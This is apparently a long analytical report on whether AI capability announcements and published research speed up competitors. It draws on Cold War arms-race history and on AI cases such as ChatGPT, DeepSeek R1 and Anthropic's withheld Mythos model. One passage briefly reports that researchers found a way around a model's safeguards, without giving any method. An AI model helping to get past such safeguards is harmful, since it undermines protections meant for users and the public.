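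The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project through its spies and had started a small programme of its own during the war. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, to build a bomb as fast as possible. The historian David Holloway treats Hiroshima as the turning point. The bomb's use proved that it worked and showed what it could do to the balance of power. The Smyth Report, the official American account of the project, also gave Soviet scientists some information about methods that August, but Stalin's new urgency came from the explosion.

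In Bas and Coe's model, the United States was now the leader, watching a rival get closer to the bomb. Its intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely have one by 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Many senior American officials called for massive rearmament only after this test, and the United States carried it out within two years, after the Korean War had begun.

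Some historians, such as Marc Trachtenberg, think the United States did not launch a preventive war because of the military toll it would have taken. George Quester and Scott Silverstone emphasise moral objections. Bas and Coe suggest that the Americans also thought they had time, although they admit that their model can't show which explanation is right. If Bas and Coe are correct, Soviet secrecy lowered the risk of war in the late 1940s but increased the shock when the secret came out. The American reaction increased spending and the number of weapons on both sides.

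### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes could photograph only parts of the country, and intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles within a few years. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy promised to close this "missile gap".

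The United States began receiving satellite photographs in August 1960. In June 1961, its intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. By September, they had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25, but the true number was only a handful.

On October 21, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear strength. He listed some 600 heavy bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He did not mention the satellites his government had used to measure Soviet forces.

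Khrushchev already knew most of what Roswell Gilpatric's 1961 speech revealed about Soviet and American missiles. But he learned from it that the Americans knew how few missiles he had, and that the rest of the world would know too. His boasts had given him influence that he could now keep only by acquiring real missiles.

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba, from which medium-range weapons could reach the United States. Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's intelligence chief, later linked this decision to the American disclosure of nuclear superiority. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, but that the missiles would also have evened the balance of power. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives, describe both Cuba and American superiority as motives. American missiles in Turkey and the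 unresolved dispute over Berlin may have contributed as well.

The speech is therefore a plausible cause of the Cuban missile crisis but not an established one. Even without it, Soviet leaders would have known they were behind. Some apparent reactions to the speech also have other explanations. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke.

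Discovering that there was no gap did not lead the United States to build fewer missiles either. White House advisers thought a much smaller force would be enough. In David Halberstam's account, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed with them but proposed 950 Minuteman missiles because he didn't think he could go to Congress with fewer. The air force wanted far more. The United States eventually deployed 1,000, and the Soviet Union overtook it in intercontinental missiles around 1970.

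In 1967 McNamara gave another explanation, saying that the United States had built more than it needed because it didn't know what the Soviet Union planned to build. Satellites had shown him existing launchers but not future ones, and a missile force takes years to plan. His explanation supports Jervis's argument, although it also let him avoid blaming politics at home. President Johnson said the same year that satellite photographs had shown that many earlier American fears were unfounded.

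Better information removed one reason for American spending, but too late to change the programme, and it may have led Khrushchev to take a much greater risk. Later, satellites let each side count the other's missiles well enough to sign treaties limiting them, the first in 1972.

### A renunciation that was not believed

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years and turned part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick, into a cancer research centre. In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided no inspectors.

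The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme. It set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat.

Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. American intelligence services were partly to blame for this distrust, because they had used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about chemical weapons. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, they also spread false reports of a secret biological programme.

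Motives other than disbelief could also explain the Soviet expansion. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in their history of the programme how leading Soviet biologists persuaded the government that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Military money would also help Soviet biology catch up with the West after official ideology had suppressed genetics for decades. These scientists and the army had reasons to expand the programme whatever the Americans did, and belief in a secret American programme was convenient for them. Because the treaty provided for no inspectors, cheating was also attractive to a government that believed the Americans had stopped, since it would then have a monopoly.

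The Soviets' visit to American sites, when it finally came, suggests that both explanations are partly true. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured Fort Detrick and other sites. He saw abandoned buildings and civilian research, and concluded that the Americans really had ended their weapons programme. By his account, the delegation's official report nevertheless claimed to have found evidence of one. The visit had not removed his superiors' reasons for wanting to find something.

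Nixon's disclosure was true, but it did not slow the Soviet programme. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's first model, the United States stopped and its rival never believed it had. The convention may still have done some good. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the norm against biological weapons has at least slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists.

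### Weapons can be counted

OpenAI has suggested that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to AI. In both, a few rivals compete over a powerful technology whose consequences nobody fully understands. But the disclosures that calmed earlier races concerned objects that outsiders could count. A battleship took about two years to build in an open shipyard, and a satellite could photograph a missile launcher. Sarah Kreps observes in the RAND and Perry World House collection that developers can copy, hide or selectively reveal AI code, and that much of their progress lies in data and software.

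AI depends on large data centres, which outsiders can see from above and whose power use they can estimate. But Brundage notes that even an exact map of the world's AI hardware would not show who controls it, what they use it for or how efficient their algorithms are. A count of processors is therefore closer to the kind of information that alarmed the British in 1909, the size of Krupp's factories, than to a count of finished guns.

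Soviet engineers also could not learn how to build submarine missiles from Gilpatric's statement that the United States had 96 of them. But competitors can learn from an announcement about an AI system which methods are worth trying, as the observer who worked out OpenAI's text-insertion technique showed. Hiroshima is the closer parallel, because it proved to the Soviet government that the effort to build an atomic bomb would succeed.

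Information about AI also goes out of date faster. An accurate list of German ships would have been useful for months, because a shipyard couldn't quickly finish a battleship in secret. The lead in AI often changes hands within two months, so developers would learn very little about who was ahead from a yearly exchange like the one Britain and Germany discussed.

The states in these races usually did not endanger their whole population to go faster, which is the safety tradeoff that matters for AI. A British dreadnought built in a hurry endangered its crew rather than the whole country. The Soviet biological weapons programme comes closest to such a tradeoff, since the Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens, but secrecy probably contributed more to those deaths than haste. These cases are therefore better evidence about spending, speed and the risk of war than about whether competitors skip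 safety tests.

The RAND and Perry World House papers draw different lessons from this history. Kreps blames the crises between 1945 and 1962 on uncertainty and concludes that AI development would be safer if it were fast and visible. She means moderate openness, in which governments and rival companies can follow test results and the scale of training but cannot see a system's full design. The missile gap fits this argument poorly, because the most dangerous crisis of the period came a year after the Americans had resolved their main uncertainty about Soviet missiles and told the world. They still did not know how Khrushchev would respond to being exposed.

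James Fearon thinks that advanced AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, because a state with well-hidden nuclear weapons could still retaliate. If governments accept his argument, a rival's lead in AI should frighten them less than the American atomic monopoly frightened Stalin. In his paper, Karl Mueller puts more weight on what leaders believe, and they may not accept that argument. He lists transparency among the ways to reassure a rival that might otherwise attack, but warns that sharing technology and developing it openly can also make a rival more capable of attacking.

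Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe draw a different lesson from missiles. In the early 1960s, space rockets and military missiles looked much alike. By the 1970s, the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened underground silos but still launched satellites from above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to make military AI just as easy to distinguish from civilian AI, partly because inspecting the AI itself could expose too many secrets.

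Other researchers doubt that AI progress will provoke an attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The second claim fits the Musket Wars but not American behaviour in the late 1940s. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there would be no obvious threshold for striking. Greater transparency could weaken both obstacles.

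*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself harder to cripple, whatever the pace of the race. Mueller also advises a leading country whose rival already feels insecure not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. He doubts that the American government could follow this advice even if it wanted to, because AI companies attract investment by making the largest claims they can.

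## Have AI capability announcements made competitors move faster?

An announcement speeds up a competitor only if the competitor learns something new from it and changes its plans as a result. AI companies announce new capabilities every few weeks, and competitors often follow soon after with something of their own, but this timing alone doesn't show that the announcement sped them up. Training a frontier model takes months, so a company that releases one two weeks after a rival's announcement could have changed little besides the release date.

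Most announcements come with a product, and a company losing customers to a better chatbot will respond even if it has learned nothing about the technology. Evidence about disclosure itself therefore has to come from cases where a developer reveals what it has or plans without putting it on sale. There are few such cases, and the best is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in detail in April 2026 but withheld from the general public.

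### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within a month, Google's management had declared an internal emergency, a "code red", over the threat to its search business. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked the company's founders for advice on getting AI search products to market faster, according to TechHQ's *The AI race is intensifying as Google unveils Bard, a ChatGPT rival*. By January, Google planned to show 20 new AI products during the year, according to UC Today's *Google In 'Code Red' AI Response to ChatGPT* (2023). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to the public on March 21.

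Google also seems to have given up some safety. The New York Times described an internal presentation that proposed a "green lane" for faster ethical reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Bloomberg later reported that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard unready. The manager replied that senior executives had decided to launch it.

But Google already knew what the technology could do before ChatGPT came out. It had shown the public its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, as Pichai pointed out in the Bard announcement quoted by the Latin Times (2023). OpenAI had also been selling developers access to models similar to the one behind ChatGPT, without causing an emergency at Google. In December 2022, Google learned that millions of people wanted a chatbot and might use it instead of a search engine, which it could not have learned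 from a technical report.

ChatGPT's release may have sped Google up only slightly. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). If he meant a few months after ChatGPT, Google released Bard at about the time it would have launched a chatbot anyway, since Bard came out less than four months after ChatGPT. His account may be biased in Google's favor, but nobody outside the company has a better estimate.

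China's reaction is also hard to isolate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2022 to early 2025 a "Catch-Up Era" in which the government loosened its restrictions on AI, but says the aim was economic growth.

### OpenAI's response to Gemini 3

Three years later the two companies' roles were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and on December 1 Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. He postponed advertising and other projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

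Customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI had built it before declaring a "code red" in response to Google. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the work had taken "many months" and that the code red was not the reason for the timing. The Verge's sources disagreed about the timing, saying that pressure from competitors had moved the launch forward from later in December, according to a passage reproduced in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. If they were right, OpenAI gained less than three weeks. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* reports that some employees wanted a later date so that they could improve the model, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped safety tests.

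Better information soon calmed OpenAI. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, and that he expected to end the code red in January. However, that information came from the market's response to Gemini, not from anything Google disclosed.

### DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper on its methods, and offered a free app. A week later, the app was the most downloaded in Apple's US App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or about $590 billion, in a day.

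DeepSeek reported in late December that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure later alarmed investors more than any other, but markets barely moved until R1 and its popular app drew attention to it. Investors can therefore ignore a disclosure at first and panic over it a month later.

Altman responded on the day of the crash by promising that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Few executives have said so plainly that they would speed up because of a rival. But OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on schedule on January 31. Altman had said on January 17 that it was about two weeks away. R1's openness seems to have made OpenAI more open, and this change was more visible than any change in speed. R1 showed users its full reasoning, and in early February OpenAI began to show a more detailed version of o3-mini's. Altman also said that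 his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and it released two of them that August.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety the day R1 came out, and had signed an order to remove barriers to AI development on January 23, before the crash. Several states and federal agencies then banned the DeepSeek app from government devices. In April the Commerce Department restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which officials had discussed doing under Biden, and in July the government reversed the restriction. R1 probably added urgency to policies that were already under discussion.

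Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that R1 revealed a smaller Chinese lag than people abroad had assumed, and that many officials in Beijing were probably surprised too. In the race models, news that a gap is narrower than expected encourages both sides to race harder. Governments can also try to hinder the rival. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, as DW reported.

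### Spending after Stargate

The day after R1 came out, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House. They said they would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The announcement took no customers from competitors, so it is a cleaner test of disclosure than the releases of ChatGPT or Gemini 3. But the partners disclosed only a plan, and Elon Musk said within hours that they didn't have the money.

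Three large competitors published their 2025 spending plans over the next 16 days: Meta on January 24, Alphabet on February 4 and Amazon on February 6. The table compares these plans with the companies' earlier spending on buildings and equipment.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Plan for 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Planned growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $28 billion | $39 billion | $60–65 billion | 40% | 53–66% |
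| Alphabet | $32 billion | $53 billion | $75 billion | 63% | 43% |
| Amazon | $53 billion | $83 billion | about $100 billion | 57% | 20% |

If Stargate had set off a spending race, the three companies should have planned faster spending growth for 2025 than they had in 2024, but only Meta did. Together, they had raised their spending by about 55% in 2024 and planned to raise it by about 36% in 2025. They increased their planned spending later in the year, but by then they had many other reasons to. Meta had told investors in October 2024 to expect significant growth, and Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending on AI data centres on January 3, more than two weeks before Stargate was announced.

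R1 makes the test harder to interpret because it suggested that good models might need less computing power than investors thought, while Stargate suggested that OpenAI expected to need far more. The two came a day apart, so nobody can say what the competitors would have announced after only one of them.

The clearest imitation came from the French government. In February, Emmanuel Macron presented €109 billion of planned AI investment as France's equivalent of Stargate. Stargate clearly influenced how he described the plan, but much of the money was to come from foreign investors, who had probably begun negotiating before the Stargate announcement.

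### What Anthropic revealed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic limited access to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It published a 245-page system card but not the training methods.

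Even this case involved more than disclosing a capability. Google, a direct competitor, was one of the partners and could use the model. American officials knew about the model before the public did, because Anthropic had been discussing it with them. In the announcement, Anthropic also hinted at its methods by attributing the hacking skills to general progress in coding and reasoning. A rival could infer that it might reach the same point without a special programme.

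### What OpenAI did next

At first sight, OpenAI reacted quickly. Two days after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. On April 14 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model with fewer restrictions on security work. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) called this OpenAI's answer to Mythos. About a week later, OpenAI publicly released a new model, GPT-5.5, with safeguards against hacking.

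By April 30, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. No model before Mythos had finished the attack.

OpenAI can't have trained such a model in three weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on April 10 that OpenAI was already preparing GPT-5.5. The programme through which it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber had begun in February, and OpenAI said it was preparing for the stronger models it expected to release over the next few months. The Mythos announcement may have brought the April 14 launch forward, but no published schedule exists to check this against.

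The episode is better evidence of how badly developers judge each other's progress. Anthropic had estimated that a competitor would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, but OpenAI was only weeks behind. Disclosure could correct this kind of error, but the correction might not have made Anthropic more careful. If Anthropic had known how close OpenAI was, it would have had less reason to think that withholding Mythos would give defenders much time, and more reason to worry about losing customers by waiting.

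### What the American government did next

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The quick response suggests that the Treasury acted at least partly on what Anthropic had told officials privately.

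Bessent was already concerned before Mythos, because banks had warned him earlier in the year that advanced models could threaten the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Mythos "ramped up the pressure", according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). He later helped shape an executive order that created a voluntary government review of advanced models. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) also found that Mythos had accelerated existing worries. It reports that the government struggled to respond, with Bessent and the national cyber director arguing over who was responsible for what while the White House repeatedly delayed the order.

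The government wanted to review such models, but it also wanted the capability for itself. Within ten days of the announcement it was seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and the two were in court. By June, about six Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the National Security Agency on offensive operations (Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026), so the government was also using such models against its adversaries.

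The US government's harshest measure came after Anthropic put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale in June. Amazon's researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about the problem on June 11, according to Fortune (2026). The next day the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (O'Brien, 2026, *China may have accessed Mythos*). The department later lifted the controls.

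Capability alone doesn't explain how the government acted either. On June 22, OpenAI updated its own restricted hacking model, which rivalled Mythos, and the White House hardly reacted, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, the flaw in Fable and the way Anthropic had publicised Mythos could each partly explain the difference.

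### What China did next

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of reactions from that April, describes the mood in the technology press as grudging respect, and one outlet defended the decision to withhold the model. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC were more worried. They said the gap in security technology could widen because Chinese companies could not join Project Glasswing, so their Western competitors would repair shared software first. The business publication Founder Park argued that if leading developers stopped selling their best models, followers could no longer train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. In that case, withholding a model would slow competitors even if announcing it made them try harder.

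Chinese developers kept trying to match Mythos after it was announced, but they had already been chasing the American frontier for years. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In August, ByteDance was building a rival to Mythos, according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026). Even if Tang is right, China could take up to nine months from the announcement to match Mythos, which would not necessarily be faster than the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured for earlier models.

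Estimates differ on how far Chinese models have caught up. RANE (2026) describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, while Webster cites an American and British government analysis that rated the best Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking. Both could be true, since offensive hacking requires exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

The Chinese government did not visibly change its policy in the first three months. In July Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on exports of China's own most advanced models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes this as mirroring the American controls of June. If so, Beijing was responding to those controls, and only indirectly to Anthropic's disclosure. Chinese companies kept releasing strong models openly, and their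 leaders told visitors that they felt no government pressure to stop, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

Webster suggests that Chinese officials are this patient partly because the best open Chinese models trail the American frontier by about six months. The officials can expect the Americans to run into new dangers first, and can still block a release if something goes wrong. A leader that reports its models' dangers may therefore make a follower feel safer about continuing at full speed.

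The announcement may have done more to increase hostility. Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as potential weapons and asked why Anthropic had denied China access for ordinary purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. They planned no immediate action but were preparing countermeasures. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, explained in a widely read post why he had joined what he called an arms race. He said that other companies would build their models whether or not he slowed down, and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Anthropic's chief executive had by then spent years arguing for export controls against China, so Mythos alone can't explain the hostility.

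### Did anyone become more careful?

OpenAI probably did not copy Anthropic's caution when it restricted its hacking models, because its invitation-only programme began two months before the Mythos announcement. Axios first reported that OpenAI was staggering the release of its new general model, which would have been close imitation, but corrected the story to say that the restricted product was separate. OpenAI had also withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, as R&D World notes. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that when OpenAI did restrict a whole family of new models, GPT-5.6, the US government chose who could use them.

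The case that developers imitate one another is stronger for safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out which safety measures it would require as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped prompt them, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

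In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. Anthropic gave up the commitment because of the general progress it could see competitors making, and no single disclosure caused the decision.

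None of these cases shows a developer slowing down merely because a competitor revealed its systems' capabilities. The slowdowns announced later in 2026 followed both security incidents and appeals for restraint.

### Release dates as evidence

No quantitative study has isolated the effect of disclosure on rivals' release dates or spending. Qi's paper comes closest to the subject, but it is a theoretical model that uses recent events as illustrations. In the model, two firms improve their products over time, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market. In an example where that share is 70%, they release in about a sixth of the time a monopolist would take. Each firm already knows how good the other's product is, so neither would learn anything from an announcement.

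Qi predicts that competitors will release models close together, and cites the November 2025 releases from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Qi puts the four releases within six days, but the dates listed in the paper run from November 12 to November 24. None of the companies could have trained a model in that time, so at most they adjusted their launch dates. They might also have released together because they received new chips at about the same time or all wanted to launch before the end of the year.

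The paper also reports that 29 months passed between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but only four between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI made all three models, so these figures show that one company sped up but don't measure how quickly rivals respond to each other.

A convincing study would need companies' internal schedules from before and after a rival's announcement. It would also need enough announcements made without a product launch to compare with ordinary launches. Lawsuits or official investigations might eventually make some schedules public, but announcements without a launch, like the one about Mythos, are still too rare for that comparison.

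## How much do competitors and malicious users learn from what is published?

A competitor already working as hard as it can may still speed up if it learns a better method from someone else. Most of the race models leave out this possibility. Published research may also show malicious users how to do harm, which is a separate concern because they aren't trying to win the race.

### Data, ideas and attention

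In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) classified the risks of spreading information partly by what the recipient learns. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable recipient needs to work out the details. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. An adversary has many ways to do harm and doesn't know which to try first, so a list of the most serious ones saves it a long search.

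Announcing that a method works gives away that idea, even if the developer removes data from the report before publishing it. Bostrom notes that trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### The physicists' silence and the Smyth Report

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for reactions to a discovery about uranium that he had helped make two years earlier. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

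The Americans had agreed not to publish their results so that Germany wouldn't see them, and this did protect some data. Enrico Fermi withheld his finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But Flyorov inferred from the same silence that the Americans were working on a bomb. His inference probably mattered less to Stalin than the British reports on the bomb that Soviet spies had been sending since 1941. The Americans would have given less away if they had kept publishing harmless papers on fission.

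The Smyth Report, which the US government published six days after Hiroshima, explained which ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium had worked but left out the design of the bomb. The United States had spent heavily on several methods at once because it didn't know which would succeed, but a reader of the report could know in advance. Soviet spies had already obtained more detail, but few Soviet scientists were allowed to see their reports. Any engineer could read the Smyth Report, and the Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies of a translation.

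One change to the text shows how an attention hazard works. The first edition mentioned that fission by-products could "poison" a reactor by absorbing the neutrons it needs, but the next edition left this out. Arnold Kramish, who studied the Soviet programme at RAND, noticed that the Russian translation included it. The Soviet editors had apparently compared the two editions, so the deletion showed them which passage the Americans wanted to hide.

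### What OpenAI revealed about o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

OpenAI also revealed that its general method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Two graphs showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more of this training and with more time to think, but they didn't show how much computing power this took.

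OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm behind o1, the training problems or how it scored answers. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, who saw only a summary. Its reasons for hiding the reasoning included competitive advantage and the wish to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look acceptable. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) rates the model's risks but describes its training only in general terms.

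OpenAI withheld the data but published the idea behind o1, which was reinforcement learning. Outsiders didn't know how far to trust this account. Many suspected that o1 relied on something more elaborate, such as a search through many possible lines of reasoning, and some spent months on theories of this kind.

### How DeepSeek matched it

Ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model. It seemed stronger than o1-preview on mathematics, similar on coding and weaker on other tasks, according to *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from that day. The finished model, R1, followed in January 2025, four months after o1-preview and six weeks after the full o1. It scored 80% on the AIME and 72% on a test of graduate-level science questions, on which OpenAI had reported 77% for o1.

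DeepSeek was not alone. Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December, and Moonshot released one on the same day as R1.

DeepSeek published its method, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a fairly simple procedure:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question.
2. A program checks them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running computer code against a set of tests.
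3. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other answers to the same question, using (r − mean)/standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
4. The algorithm makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, then moves on to new questions.

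After 10,400 rounds, the model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 16% to 78%, although nobody had shown it examples of good reasoning. It also learned to write longer answers and check its own work. DeepSeek then trained it further to make its reasoning readable and improve its performance on ordinary tasks.

DeepSeek had published this training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. Its staff already had the main tool, so OpenAI could at most have shown them that it was worth using on a large scale. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that this was decisive, because o1's release settled whether the approach would scale and competitors then redirected their work towards a "confirmed target". The sequence of events fits, but DeepSeek had a working preview within ten weeks, so it had probably started before o1 was released. Without DeepSeek's internal records,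 nobody can say how much time, if any, the release saved it.

The older case of GPT-3 suggests that something other than a missing method often holds competitors back. OpenAI published the model's size, design and training data mix in May 2020. Outside researchers could not obtain the weights of a full-size imitation until Meta released one in May 2022, almost two years later. Competitors matched o1 much faster, even though OpenAI had hidden its method. By 2024, AI companies had far more money, chips and experienced engineers, and these seem to have mattered more than the missing details.

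### What would withholding a report have prevented?

If OpenAI had released o1 without publishing anything about it, competitors would still have seen the model pause before answering and could have measured its scores within days. They would have missed some useful hints, namely OpenAI's graphs and its mention of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI could have hidden the proof that the approach worked only by keeping the model secret, and it would then have lost the model's customers.

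DeepSeek's paper taught its readers much more than OpenAI's announcement did. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) observes that the field previously had no clear founding paper on reasoning models, only "potentially misleading blog posts". DeepSeek didn't release its training data, but other groups soon got similar methods to work. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said R1 might have inspired almost all later work that year on reinforcement learning in language models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

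OpenAI and Google already had reasoning models when DeepSeek published its R1 paper, so the paper mainly helped universities, smaller companies and developers that had fallen behind. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built the model. If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, OpenAI and Google would probably have had about the same lead, but fewer others would have caught up with DeepSeek. The paper therefore intensified the race mostly by adding capable competitors.

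Distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the leader's answers, works even if the leader publishes no methods. In DeepSeek's own tests, a small model trained on R1's answers solved 73% of the AIME math problems, while the same model trained with reinforcement learning instead solved 47%.

DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's models in this way. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of it but gave no details. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The researchers could hardly have copied o1's full reasoning in bulk, because OpenAI had hidden it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

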